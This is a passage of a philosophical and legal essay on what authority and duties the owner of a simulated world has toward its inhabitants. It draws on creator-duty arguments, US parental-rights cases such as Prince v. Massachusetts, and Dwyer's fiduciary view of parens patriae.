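Swan thinks mature agents come under God's authority by agreement. His main example is the covenant at Sinai in the Hebrew Bible, where Moses reads out the terms and the people promise to keep them. Later generations renew it. Its dietary rules do not bind the neighbouring peoples, who never agreed to it, or even foreigners living among the Israelites. Swan adds that the rules suit adults because they are general and public. A parent can tell one daughter to finish her homework at the kitchen table and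 let her sister do as she likes, but adults can reasonably expect to know the rules in advance and to have the same rules as everyone else.

Swan says the Israelites could have refused, but this is open to doubt because they were in a desert, dealing with a power that had just devastated Egypt. Inhabitants of a simulation might be even less free to refuse, since the world's owner could threaten the harvest or rewrite them until they agreed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even digital minds as capable as human adults, particularly when someone has engineered that consent. An owner who wanted authority by agreement would first have to make it safe for the inhabitants to refuse.

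### A maker who can be wrong

Hadsell wrote about God, and several steps of his argument change when the maker is human. The step about holiness does not apply. No human maker is too holy to associate with the inhabitants, so nobody needs to reform them before a relationship can begin.

People still have a duty to look after anyone whose needs they have caused. Hadsell does not discuss unplanned conception, because God cannot create anyone by accident, but a programmer could do so if a model of crop prices turned out to contain beings who feel hunger. The comparison with the driver suggests that the programmer would still have a duty to look after them, since people have duties to those they injure by accident.

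But the maker may not have to carry out the duty in person. Anca Gheaus, a philosopher who writes about parenthood, objects that the driver must make sure the victim gets care but need not provide it. Hadsell calls this a serious problem for his account of human parents. He avoids it in God's case because he thinks only God can satisfy people's deepest spiritual need. A human maker is not irreplaceable in this way. If another competent person would run the world decently, the maker could fulfil the duty by handing the world over to them, and so could not cite the duty as a reason for keeping control.

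Hadsell's limit on the content of commands also applies to human makers, and it is more useful there. He holds that God has authority only to make people holy, so a cruel command would have no authority. A human maker's authority would likewise extend only to commands that serve the inhabitants' care and upbringing. Unlike God, a human maker could easily mistake a cruel command for a helpful one, which is a reason to let an outsider check the maker's commands.

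Responsibility for an artificial mind can also come from the law. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It appears to base Anthropic's oversight of Claude on the company's responsibility for the model under current laws and norms, rather than on having made it. Legal responsibility can justify control for the public's sake, whether or not the model itself owes anything, much as liability for bites justifies keeping a dog on a lead. A critic in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that the document borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product. The article also reports a comparison of the project to raising a child. If that comparison were exact, the company's authority would end when the model matured, and somebody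 would have to decide when it had.

### What makers owe

A maker can owe the inhabitants a great deal even without a right to rule them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a robot with a human range of thought and feeling that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its builder would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare this with a couple who give their son eight happy years and then painlessly kill him because they would prefer a boat. Hardly anyone would excuse the couple on the grounds that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was 18.

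Schwitzgebel and Garza reverse the argument from the gift of life. They argue that people who deliberately create a being with human-like feelings and intelligence owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and usually for many of its features, perhaps including how happy it normally feels. They think a god's relation to a creature may be the best comparison when someone has profound control over a mind and its surroundings. They mean this almost literally for the manager of a simulated world. If the inhabitants had a word for "god", it might refer to the manager, who would probably have a god's obligation to prevent their needless suffering.

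Murphy denies that creators have such a special duty, at least in God's case. He agrees that God must not intend evil for creatures, but thinks this would hold even if God had not made them. He argues that creating something is only causing it to exist, and does not subject the creator to special rules the way making a promise does. He adds that an artist need only respond to their own painting in the ways its value demands of everyone.

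Satta, in *Is There a Duty-Generating Special Relationship of Creator to Creature?*, answers that paintings have no feelings and that causing can be enough. He imagines a Game Master who selects unwitting people to spend several years in an enclosed world full of pointless hardships, which the Game Master could remove with almost no effort. Satta thinks the Game Master owes the players enough good to make those years worth their while. He proposes that someone acquires a duty to promote another being's welfare when two conditions hold:

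- they voluntarily place that being in wholly new circumstances without its consent;
- they can promote its welfare at virtually no cost to themselves.

Creation always meets the first condition, because nobody can consent to being created. In a later version of the story, the Game Master picks people from a catalogue and engineers bring them into existence as adults. A predecessor has set the game so that most of them will soon be ill and in agony, and tornadoes will destroy whatever they build. The Game Master did not choose these settings and took nobody from an earlier life. Satta thinks it is still clear that the Game Master must change the settings, and it is hard to disagree.

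The duty requires only that the players' lives be worth living on balance, apart from harm they bring on themselves. A great enough burden on the Game Master might outweigh it, and players who understand their situation can decline the help. Satta separately holds that nobody may fill other people's lives with gratuitous hardship. That forbids an owner from staging even an occasional famine in the example world, whoever made the inhabitants and even if their lives would still be worth living. The special duty matters more when the program's own weather causes a drought, because a maker who could end it with a keystroke would not be free to leave it alone, though a stranger might be.

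It is less clear whether the buyer of the example world has a duty to care for the 400. Satta's principle applies to whoever put them in their circumstances, and that was the maker. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively extend the obligation to consider an AI's welfare from its original developer to anyone who causes a particular instance of it to exist. The buyer would therefore have this duty to any inhabitants he copied or restarted, but the 400 were already running when he bought them. Schwitzgebel and Garza also include people who adopt an artificial being from its previous caretaker. They don't defend this at length, but there is a good reason for it. A man who takes over an orphanage has not caused any of the children to exist, but from then on they depend on him, and other people who might have fed them can no longer reach them.

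Bostrom and Shulman also hold that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They suggest that digital actors who are faring well could play characters in pain, as human actors do. An owner could therefore have drama without making any inhabitants go hungry.

### Gods and human makers

Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, points out that our judgements about God and about artificial minds should inform each other. If we think that human-level artificial minds would not owe us worship merely because we made them, that is some evidence that people do not owe God worship merely because God made them. If we think we would have to promote the welfare of minds we created, it becomes harder to explain why a good God allows so much suffering. Brecka does not insist that the two cases are alike, and notes that human beings are far from perfectly good, but anyone who judges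 the cases differently should be able to explain why.

The comparison counts against the idea that creation alone earns obedience. Few people would think that a thinking adult has to obey a programmer just because the programmer wrote her. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar point by asking whether you would have to obey Satan if you discovered that he had created you. Someone who thinks God is different needs a reason other than creation, such as God's goodness or an agreement.

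It is less clear that human makers share God's freedom from special duties. Murphy denies that God must promote creatures' welfare, partly because he thinks ordinary human morality, which treats suffering as something to prevent, does not bind God. But that morality does bind the owner of a computer, so a reader could accept everything Murphy says about God and still consistently believe that human makers must look after what they make.

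### What the owner may command

The owner of the example world has never given its inhabitants a command. Under Locke's principle that a law binds only those who can know about it, the owner's private wishes bind nobody, however thoroughly he enforces them.

If he announced himself, he would still have no authority over the adults among the 400, because they can judge for themselves and have agreed to nothing. He could warn them that a huge new city would overload the machine, and they would then have good reason not to build it. He could also propose a standing rule about such projects. If they agreed to it, the rule might bind them, provided he had told them the truth, guaranteed the harvests whatever they answered, and left their minds alone. It would bind their grandchildren only if they accepted it themselves.

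Locke derives parental power from the work of raising a child, so if some of the 400 are children, their own parents already hold it. The owner could acquire it only by raising a child whom nobody else in the world was raising. An orphan in his care would have to obey him if he told her to take her medicine or go to school, but not if he ordered her to go hungry for his amusement. His authority would end when she could reason well enough to run her own life. Over an inhabitant who never reached that point, it could last a lifetime, with the same limit on what he could order.

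The owner might lose even this limited authority. In Locke's view, parents lose their authority when they abandon the care that justifies it, and an owner who orders a famine whenever he is bored has done much worse than lapse a few times. But he would still control the simulation, and as long as he did, he would owe the inhabitants ordinary harvests.

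## The view that parents are presumed fit, and where courts limit them

If parents hold their authority for the child's benefit, somebody has to judge whether they are using it that way. American courts initially leave that judgement to the parents. They presume that a parent is fit, meaning that the parent acts in the child's interests, until someone proves otherwise. A social worker's belief that she could raise the child better is not enough alone to overcome this presumption.

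The owner of the example world would like to be presumed fit, as parents are. He would then not have to justify how he runs the world, and the overseer would have to prove that something was badly wrong before giving him any orders. Whether he deserves this presumption depends on why parents are given it.

### Why leave parents alone

The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman based parents' rights on intimacy in *Rights of Children, Rights of Parents, and the Moral Basis of the Family* (1980). He thought close relationships give people much of what makes life worth living, and that such relationships need privacy and freedom from outside direction. A father who had to clear every bedtime and punishment with an official would be more like the state's employee than a parent. Schoeman accepted that the state may step in when a child is in serious danger, but not just because another household would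 serve the child a little better.

A parent's authority has to come from the child's need for someone to decide. Intimacy explains why outsiders should hesitate to interfere in a family, but it doesn't explain why the parent should be in charge, since marriage is intimate too and we don't infer that one spouse may govern the other.

The law professor Joseph Goldstein, the psychoanalyst Anna Freud and the child psychiatrist Albert Solnit based their argument on the child's needs. In *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973), they held that a child becomes attached to whoever looks after it from day to day, related or not, and that breaking this attachment does harm. A separation that seems short to a court can feel endless to a toddler. Their second book, *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979), is about when the state may intrude on a family at all. It argues that young children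 need to feel that their parents are in control, and that an investigation can damage that feeling even if it finds nothing wrong. The three also thought the state "too crude an instrument" to replace a parent.

They therefore wanted a short list of grounds for intervention, fixed in advance, such as serious bodily injury by a parent or refusal of treatment that would save the child's life. They left out emotional neglect because they thought the term was so vague that officials would use it to enforce their own ideas of good parenting. The drawback is that a child whose parents ignored her for years without injuring her might get no help.

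Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift consider the interests of both children and parents in *Family Values* (2014). They argue that adults have a weighty interest in being parents, because loving and being responsible for a dependent child is a distinct kind of relationship that friendship cannot replace. An adequate parent may therefore keep a child whom someone else would raise slightly better. If only children's interests counted, it would be hard to say why the state should not give each newborn to whoever would raise it best.

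This right extends only as far as the relationship requires. Parents need to be free to read their children bedtime stories and share their enthusiasms with them, but Brighouse and Swift deny that parents need to be free to buy a child a place at an elite school. Parents also may not stop a child from becoming able to judge the parents' values for herself. Dwyer goes further and rejects any right held for the parent's own sake.

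### What American courts have protected

The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court read "liberty" as including the freedom to bring up children. Nebraska had banned teaching foreign languages to young pupils, and the Court reversed the conviction of a teacher who had taught a ten-year-old to read German. The Court recalled Plato's proposal for a city where parents would not know their own children, and considered it wholly foreign to American institutions.

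Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, the Court struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. It denied that a state has any general power to "standardize its children". The schools that brought the case did not dispute the state's power to inspect them or to require certain subjects, and the ruling left that power in place.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for three Amish fathers who had withdrawn their children from school after the eighth grade, though the law required attendance until 16. According to *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the justices found that high school would seriously interfere with the children's religious development by exposing them to pressure to conform to worldly ways and taking them from their community during adolescence. They also noted that nobody had shown any harm to the children's health.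 Justice William Douglas objected in part because only one of the children had testified about her wishes.

The Court gave its fullest explanation of the presumption in *Parham v. J. R.* (1979), a case about Georgia parents who committed their children to state mental hospitals. The children's lawyers wanted a formal hearing before each admission. The Court refused, reasoning that parents have the maturity and experience a child lacks, and that natural affection leads them to act in the child's best interests. But it required that a neutral person, who could be a doctor at the hospital, examine each case and be able to refuse admission.

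J. R. himself was in state custody because Georgia had removed him from his parents for neglect when he was a baby. The Court let the state agency admit him by the same procedure, partly because the agency had a legal duty to consider his interests. Three justices objected that a social worker lacks a parent's bond with the child.

Washington State once allowed anyone, at any time, to ask a court for visits with a child. After the father of two girls died, their mother limited his parents' visits, and a judge ordered more because he thought they would be good for the girls. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), six Supreme Court justices sided with the mother, though only four joined the leading opinion. That opinion held that the judge should have given special weight to the mother's view of what was best for the girls, since nobody had claimed she was unfit.

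These parents wanted German lessons, private schools, a farming life and fewer visits from grandparents. Commitment to a mental hospital was much more serious for the child, and the Court required an independent check on the parents' decision in that case. The rulings therefore support the presumption most clearly where a mistake by the parents would do limited damage.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

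Recent decisions have strengthened the position of parents, especially religious parents. *Mahmoud* arose after Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for pupils in kindergarten to fifth grade. The county at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court ordered the county to give notice and allow withdrawals while the case continued. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is no broader than necessary.

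In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* extended similar protection to parents with no religious objection. California's policies barred schools from telling parents about a pupil's change of gender identity at school unless the pupil agreed. The Court found that the parents would probably win because the policies shut them out of decisions about their children's mental health. Its order still left California free to enforce its child-abuse laws and remove children from unfit parents.

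*Mirabelli* is an interim order, issued without oral argument, and does not settle the question. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, had no doubt that parents have such rights and thought California might well have gone too far, but she objected to deciding such a difficult matter in a hurry. In April, the Court declined to review a Massachusetts case in which an appeals court had upheld a similar school policy (Religion Clause, *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students*, 2026).

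The presumption has protected parents less when their choices carry a physical risk. New York repealed its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The Second Circuit upheld the law, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud*. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Supreme Court had never set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. In June 2026, the Second Circuit upheld the law again in *Miller v. McDonald*, reasoning that it applied to all schoolchildren without a medical exemption and showed no hostility to religion.

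The Supreme Court scheduled argument for 7 December 2026 in another case from Washington State, *International Partners for Ethical Care v. Ferguson*. Gooding (2026) explains in *Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question* that the issue is whether parents may sue over a law on runaway children before any child of theirs has run away. The parents say the law reduced their authority as soon as it changed the rules. The state replies that in more than three years no licensed shelter has contacted it about a runaway seeking the kind of care the parents fear. If the parents' argument succeeded and courts extended it to world-owners, an owner could challenge an inspection law before any inspector arrived.

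### Sarah Prince and her niece

The most useful case on the limits of parental authority is the Supreme Court's *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had two young sons and legal custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. Every week Prince went out to offer the Witnesses' magazines to passers-by. She had sometimes taken the children with her, and a school attendance officer had warned her not to.

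On the evening of 18 December 1941, the children asked to come with Prince. She refused, but gave in when they cried. She and Betty stood about twenty feet apart near a street corner, where Betty held up magazines and carried a bag that advertised them at five cents a copy. Nobody took one from her. Shortly before a quarter to nine, Perkins came and gave them five minutes to leave. Prince told him that no one could stop the child, who had a God-given and constitutional right to preach. Then Prince said she was tired of going through this again and again, and took Betty home to bed.

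Massachusetts law barred boys under 12 and girls under 18 from selling newspapers, magazines or other goods in any street or public place. It also punished anyone who knowingly supplied a child with goods to sell and any parent or guardian who let the child do such work. Massachusetts courts convicted Prince on both counts and imposed moderate fines. She appealed, claiming religious freedom and supporting that claim with her right as a guardian to raise Betty in their faith.

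Justice Wiley Rutledge, writing for the majority, cited *Meyer* and *Pierce* and affirmed that the care of a child belongs first to the parents and that there is a "private realm of family life which the state cannot enter". But he held that neither religion nor parenthood puts anyone beyond regulation. The state may require children to go to school, restrict their work and have them vaccinated, whatever their parents believe. Massachusetts could not have banned adults from offering religious magazines in the street, but its power over children's activities is wider because children face dangers there that adults don't.

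Prince argued that Betty was safe because her guardian was standing nearby. Rutledge replied that an adult's presence reduces the dangers without removing them, since preaching to strangers can provoke scenes that even adults find hard to handle. He wrote that parents' freedom to make martyrs of themselves does not allow them to make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose for themselves.

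Rutledge described the state as acting as *parens patriae* and also placed child-labour laws within the police power. He appealed both to children's interest in growing up safely and to a democracy's need for them to become healthy citizens. In Betty's case both reasons supported the same result, so the Court did not have to decide what the state may do when they conflict.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He agreed that the state has more power over children than over adults, but he thought it must still prove that a restriction on religious practice is necessary to prevent a grave, immediate and substantial danger to the child. Massachusetts had cited the general evils of child labour and street life, but had produced no evidence that they harmed children who preached under adult supervision. Murphy also feared that officials would use the child-labour law against Jehovah's Witnesses. Mobs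 had beaten Witnesses and destroyed their property, and officials had already revived little-used ordinances against them.

Justice Robert Jackson, joined by two colleagues, voted to uphold the convictions but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. He thought religious activities should be almost entirely free when they concern only members of the faith, but that the state could regulate them once they affect other people's liberties or the public. In his view, Prince could be fined, whatever Betty's age, because selling magazines to the public was a way of raising money.

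Murphy had the stronger argument about the evidence. The studies the majority cited covered only children in ordinary street trades, and nothing in the case suggested that Betty had come to any harm. The principle that parents may not sacrifice a child to their own convictions is still sound, and Murphy did not reject it, but he disagreed with the majority about whether an evening on a street corner was such a sacrifice.

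### What *Prince* left undecided

The Court expressly limited its ruling to preaching on streets and in similar public places, whereas the example world runs on its owner's private machine. Prince had argued that the street was the Witnesses' church, and the Court answered that this belief did not make the public highway their property. That answer would not work against the owner, because he owns the machine.

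However, privacy alone has never protected a parent who endangers a child. Rutledge also wrote that religious freedom does not include the freedom to expose a child to ill health or death. He cited a 1903 New York case in which the courts upheld a man's conviction for failing to get medical help for a sick infant in his care. That neglect happened in a home. *Prince* did not decide such a case, but Rutledge treated the law on it as settled.

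Massachusetts also relied on an existing statute that applied to every child in the state. No equivalent law exists for simulated inhabitants, and *Prince* gives officials no power to invent one when they hear about something shocking. The penalty was a small fine, and nobody proposed taking Betty away from her aunt, so the case does not support removing a world from its owner.

Massachusetts's highest court threw out one of Prince's convictions, for refusing to tell Perkins who the child was, because the state constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. An overseer might face the same obstacle if it ordered an owner to explain famines in his simulated world, and would do better with a legal power to read the world's records itself.

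Betty's own wishes made the case hard. She testified that she was obeying God, and Prince's lawyers offered evidence that she believed she would be destroyed at Armageddon if she failed to preach, but the trial judges excluded it. For her, being sent home was itself a harm. The 400 do not want to starve, and an officer who restored their harvests would not be overriding their faith. The harm to them is also certain and severe if the technician's report is true. Murphy would have let Betty preach, but proof of a famine would satisfy even his test, because the harm is grave, immediate and substantial. A famine would also meet the much narrower standard of Goldstein, Freud and Solnit, since starvation is a serious bodily injury.

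### Would a world-owner deserve the presumption?

The famines are an extreme case. An overseer will usually know and suspect less, so it matters whether an owner should get the benefit of the doubt before anyone has proved anything.

*Parham* relied on affection because nearly all parents feel it, and because it gives children much of the protection that supervision would otherwise have to provide. When a child goes hungry, the mother usually suffers too. Nobody can say whether people who own simulated worlds generally feel anything like this for the inhabitants, because no such group exists to study. A maker who has spent ten years on a world may well love it, but that love might not protect the inhabitants, just as a novelist can love her characters and still kill them when the plot requires it. A court would have even less reason to assume affection in someone who buys a finished world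 for entertainment.

J. R.'s case suggests that a legal duty can partly substitute for affection. The buyer in the example has accepted no such duty, but a legislature could require world-owners to accept a similar one, and a court might then give some trust to owners who had fulfilled it.

Courts defer to parents partly because parents know things about their child that are hard to pass on to a judge who sees the family for an hour. This knowledge consists of thousands of small observations that nobody wrote down, such as which cry means hunger and which means boredom. The owner of a simulated world with complete records could know more about its inhabitants than any parent knows about a child, but an inspector could read the same records.

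The simulation's operator may still deserve some deference on technical matters. If the program has a fault that he has learned to work around, an overseer who doesn't know about it could cause a flood by raising the rainfall. The overseer should therefore consult him before changing the controls, but his technical knowledge gives him no special say over whether the inhabitants should eat.

Intimacy requires people to know each other, and the 400 have never heard of their owner. He may have watched one woman every day since her birth, read her letters and cried at her wedding, but she has no relationship with him. If anything, he resembles someone who has hidden a camera in her house. Neither Schoeman's argument nor Brighouse and Swift's therefore supports his authority over them, because the interest Brighouse and Swift describe is also in a relationship that the child shares.

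The owner could claim a parent's privacy only when raising an orphan he had taken in. The inhabitants' own families already have the private life that Schoeman wanted to protect. Parents in the example world put their children to bed and quarrel with them over chores, and an owner who can watch or rewrite any of them invades that life more thoroughly than any social worker could.

An overseer would also have to respect the inhabitants' privacy. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit feared the effect of an investigation on a child who sees her parents questioned. Reading a simulated world's records is less disruptive than a home visit, since the inhabitants might never know, but the inspectors would still be reading about people's marriages and illnesses. They could start with crop yields and deaths, which would be enough to show a famine, and open personal records only if doubt remained.

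The owner's most promising argument is the one in *Pierce*, that a free society should contain many ways of life and the state should not impose its own. Worlds could differ far more than families do. One might have no electricity, another no money, and a third a climate in which people sleep through the winter. An overseer who required every world to resemble a comfortable suburb would destroy much of what makes these worlds valuable, possibly including much that their inhabitants value. So the fact that a world is strange, poor or old-fashioned should not by itself count as evidence against its owner.

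The cases themselves limit this claim. Amish parents live the way they want their children to live, farming, dressing plainly and doing without the same things. The owner eats dinner while the 400 go hungry, so the famine is not part of a way of life he shares with them. The inhabitants may also have developed their own customs and religion, which respect for different ways of life would protect from the owner as well as from the overseer. Douglas's objection in *Yoder* applies with more force here, because most of the 400 are adults who can say how they want to live, and nobody has asked them.

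### Famine as worship or art

Suppose the owner now tells the overseer, sincerely, that the famines are an act of worship. His faith teaches that whoever has power over a world must test its people, and that hunger brings out their courage.

*Mahmoud* would be the owner's best precedent, because the parents there won by showing that a public policy interfered with their religious duty to their children. But those parents wanted to teach their children a set of beliefs, while the owner teaches the 400 nothing. They see the crops fail without knowing that anyone regards it as a test. Even if a court treated them as his children and applied strict scrutiny, keeping people from starving is as strong an interest as a government can have. An order to leave the harvests alone would be narrow, since he could still pray, publish his doctrines and fast himself. In Rutledge's terms, he may make a martyr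 of himself but not of them. Jackson would reach the same result for a different reason, which is that the 400 are not members of the owner's faith and the famine takes away their liberty.

The wording of the law would matter. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down ordinances in Hialeah, Florida, that in effect banned animal sacrifice by Santería followers while allowing people to kill animals for many other reasons. A law against only ritual famines would have the same defect. Banning the starvation of inhabitants for any reason would be much safer from such a challenge, and it would also address Murphy's worry about officials who use general powers to harass an unpopular faith.

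The owner might instead defend the famines as art. American law strongly protects art, including art about cruelty. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty because it covered far too much, but left alone the laws against cruelty itself. The owner is free to write a novel about a famine, but starving the inhabitants goes beyond depicting one. Artistic merit would not protect a theatre director from prosecution for locking the cast in without food.

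The case would be harder if the inhabitants shared the owner's religion and chose to fast. Adults may fast if they wish, and an overseer who forced food on them would be violating the freedom that *Pierce* and *Yoder* protect. The overseer would still have reason to check whether the owner had written that faith into them, and whether anyone who wanted to stop fasting could find something to eat. Their children would be in Betty's position, except that a long fast can kill a child.

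## The view that the state acts as trustee for the dependent alone

Dwyer argues that a state acting as parens patriae must consider only the dependent person's interests. On this view, a court that overrides a parent should not consider whether its order is easier on the parents, cheaper for taxpayers or more welcome to a church. In *Prince*, by contrast, the Supreme Court cited both the child's welfare and society's, without having to rank them. When deciding what should happen to an inhabitant, an overseer who agreed with Dwyer would disregard whatever the owner of the example world stood to gain or lose.

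### Dwyer's three conceptions

Suppose a diabetic girl's parents object to insulin on religious grounds. On what Dwyer calls the special heed conception of parens patriae, a judge makes sure the girl's interests carry weight, but balances them against those of everyone else affected, including her parents, her siblings and perhaps the health insurer. On the subgroup conception, the judge considers the interests of the girl and a privileged few, such as her parents, and ignores the insurer's. On the fiduciary conception, the judge considers only the girl's interests. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it only for that person's benefit.

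Whether the state acts as trustee for the child alone can decide a case. In 1980 a Colorado court deferred to a mother's religion and refused to order treatment for her child's seizures unless the child came to be in imminent danger of death. A trustee for the child alone would have needed to find only that treatment was best for the child.

Dwyer's argument depends on a distinction between private and public matters. A private matter concerns a central part of someone's own life, and their choice may upset other people but doesn't threaten to harm them. Whether a diabetic adult takes insulin is a private matter, but whether she drives after skipping it is a public one because she might hit somebody. The state handles public matters under the police power and weighs everyone's interests. It leaves competent adults to settle their own private matters, however strongly their relatives feel.

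Dependent people have private matters too, but somebody else must decide them. The special heed conception treats those decisions as ordinary uses of police power. Its defenders would have to explain why a person's medical care becomes a public matter just because she cannot choose it herself. Defenders of the subgroup conception would have to explain why parents' wishes count and those of a grandmother or neighbour, who may have done more of the caring, do not. The uniqueness of the bond between parent and child doesn't explain this, since every type of relationship is unique. The law also doesn't give the husband or grown children of a woman with dementia any such claim over her treatment.

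Dwyer's positive argument is that the state, which must normally stay out of people's private lives, may enter a dependent person's life because she has needs she cannot meet, and that this justifies meeting those needs but nothing further. He asks readers to imagine losing their own faculties. They would want the state to look after them but would not agree to let it use them in medical experiments, even if others gained far more than they lost. He thinks we should presume the same for people who have never been competent.

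A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on everyone's welfare, could reject this view. Dwyer accepts that, but says utilitarians should then also be ready to let the state weigh strangers' wishes in their own medical decisions. Few people would accept that. He cites the Dionne quintuplets, whom the Ontario government took from their parents in 1934, at four months old, and placed in a kind of zoo that millions of people paid to visit. If every visitor's pleasure counts, enough visitors could in principle justify the zoo. The owner of the example world could likewise sell tickets to the famines and use the visitors' pleasure to justify them. Under the fiduciary conception, the audience's pleasure doesn't count, however large the audience is.

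### Eve and her mother

The clearest judicial statement of the trustee view is the Supreme Court of Canada's *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), known as *Re Eve*. Eve, as the courts called her, was a 24-year-old woman from Prince Edward Island with an intellectual disability and a condition that made it extremely hard for her to communicate. At a school for adults with disabilities, she grew close to another student, and they talked about marriage until the school put a stop to it. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she would have to raise the baby herself, so she asked the court for permission to consent to Eve's sterilisation.

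The first judge refused permission. The province's appeal court disagreed and later authorised a hysterectomy, but the Supreme Court restored the refusal. Justice Gérard La Forest, writing for all nine judges, sympathised with the mother but gave her worries no weight. He held that a court may use parens patriae for a dependent person in an unlimited range of situations, but only "for the benefit of that person, not for that of others".

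The operation's supporters hoped to spare Eve herself the trauma of childbirth, the duties of motherhood and the management of her periods. La Forest found no evidence that her health would suffer without it. He said that many people, with or without a disability, have difficulty coping as parents, and called this a social problem outside the court's protective power. He considered a hysterectomy for hygiene clearly excessive. Since no later court could undo a mistake, he ruled that judges may use parens patriae to authorise sterilisation only as part of treating a serious illness. The legislature would have to authorise it for any other reason.

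Loyalty to Eve was not enough to decide the case. Justice Campbell, one of the appeal judges who voted for the operation, also believed that the power existed solely for her benefit. Someone devoted to Eve might have thought sterilisation would let her have the relationship her school had ended. La Forest's absolute rule also depends on the operation's permanence and on history, since two Canadian provinces had kept laws for sterilising disabled people until the early 1970s. The fiduciary conception rules out some reasons for a decision, but people can still disagree about the rest.

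Suppose the owner of the example world offers to rewrite the 400 inhabitants so that they no longer feel hunger. He could then stage famines without anyone complaining. An overseer that followed *Re Eve* would ignore the convenience to the owner and ask what the change would do for the inhabitants. They would still starve, and they would lose the sensation that tells them to look for food. The overseer should be just as wary of improvements it wants to make itself, especially irreversible ones.

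### What parents and owners lose

If the fiduciary conception is right, parents hold powers that the state has delegated to them for the child's sake, and have no right of their own to those powers. Dwyer compares parents to defence lawyers. A defendant has a right to a lawyer with substantial authority over the case, but the lawyer has no right to that authority. The legal scholar Gregg Strauss similarly treats parenthood as a political office, which the law creates and structures so that every child has an adult responsible for her. Parents could still have wide discretion, because children usually need someone close to them to decide, but they could not object to a court order on the ground that it was hard on them.

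Gheaus goes further in *The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026), arguing that the right to raise a child belongs to whichever willing person would do it best. Brighouse and Swift would let an adequate parent keep the child. Gheaus compares a parent to a man who would love to be his younger sibling's guardian, whose enthusiasm matters only as a sign that he would do it well. In practice, she would leave nearly all newborns where they are, because a baby already has a relationship with the woman who carried it and nobody can reliably identify the best parent. She also denies that a creator's duty of care entitles anyone to keep out a better carer.

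The example world's owner cannot appeal to anything like pregnancy. If someone better were willing to run the world, Gheaus's principle would give him no claim to keep it, unless the transfer endangered the inhabitants. This seems harsh on a maker who has run a decent world for ten years and could lose it to someone offering slightly better conditions, but an overseer loyal only to the inhabitants would still have reason to leave him in place, because repeated changes of control would probably be bad for them.

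Undivided loyalty is hard to apply to ordinary households. A mother who takes a better job in another city decides where both she and her son will live. If she could consider only his interests, she might have to turn the job down. Defenders can reply that children do better with contented parents, but then her contentment matters only as far as it helps him, and most people think it matters more than that. The fiduciary conception is therefore more convincing for decisions about the child's life alone, such as medical treatment. The owner of a simulated world makes fewer decisions that affect both his own life and the inhabitants' lives, because he lives outside it and does not depend on its harvests.

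In the example world, whether a woman eats is a private matter. If she is competent, the choice is hers, and whether parens patriae covers competent adults at all is a separate question. If she is not, a fiduciary must choose for her. The owner's boredom is not a reason for her to go hungry in either case. Dwyer would not let that boredom even break a tie between two options that seemed equally good for her, partly because people easily persuade themselves that what suits them harms nobody.

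The state may limit what it spends on dependants. In Dwyer's account, it first uses the police power to divide resources fairly, then picks the best option available for the dependent person. An overseer could likewise cap the electricity a simulated world draws from the public grid, and would then have to use that amount for the inhabitants' good. The inhabitants' interests will sometimes conflict, as when a dam would save one village and flood another. Trust law requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to be impartial between them, and an overseer could follow the same rule.

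### Would a child want the parents to count?

According to Dwyer, the legal scholar Scott Altman argues in *Why Parents' Interests Matter* (2022) that a fiduciary for the child should still consider the parents' interests. The fiduciary should do what the child would choose if able, Altman reasons, and a child who loved her parents and was grateful to them would take their interests into account. The law already allows something similar when a guardian continues the gifts that a woman with dementia used to make.

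Dwyer replies that nobody has evidence of how much adults, looking back, would have given up for their parents. He thinks love and gratitude are probably weakest in the cases that reach a court. Children also love other people, whose interests would have to count as well, and parents who love a child would not want her to sacrifice her welfare for them. The law permits the gifts only when they are modest and do not deprive the incompetent person of anything she needs. In *Re Eve*, Eve's mother also asked the judges to choose as Eve would have chosen. La Forest answered that this was speculation and, more basically, that a court's choice does not become Eve's because the court imagines itself in her place.

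Altman's argument is plausible for small sacrifices. A ten-year-old might accept a duller school so that her father could keep his job, and it would be odd for a fiduciary to ignore her willingness. But the argument depends on a real relationship, which the 400 do not have with their owner. If he wrote devotion to himself into their minds, he would be manufacturing the evidence that they would make sacrifices for him. The argument works better for the inhabitants' own families, since a mother in the example world might gladly eat less so that her children could eat more.

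### A state with no rival

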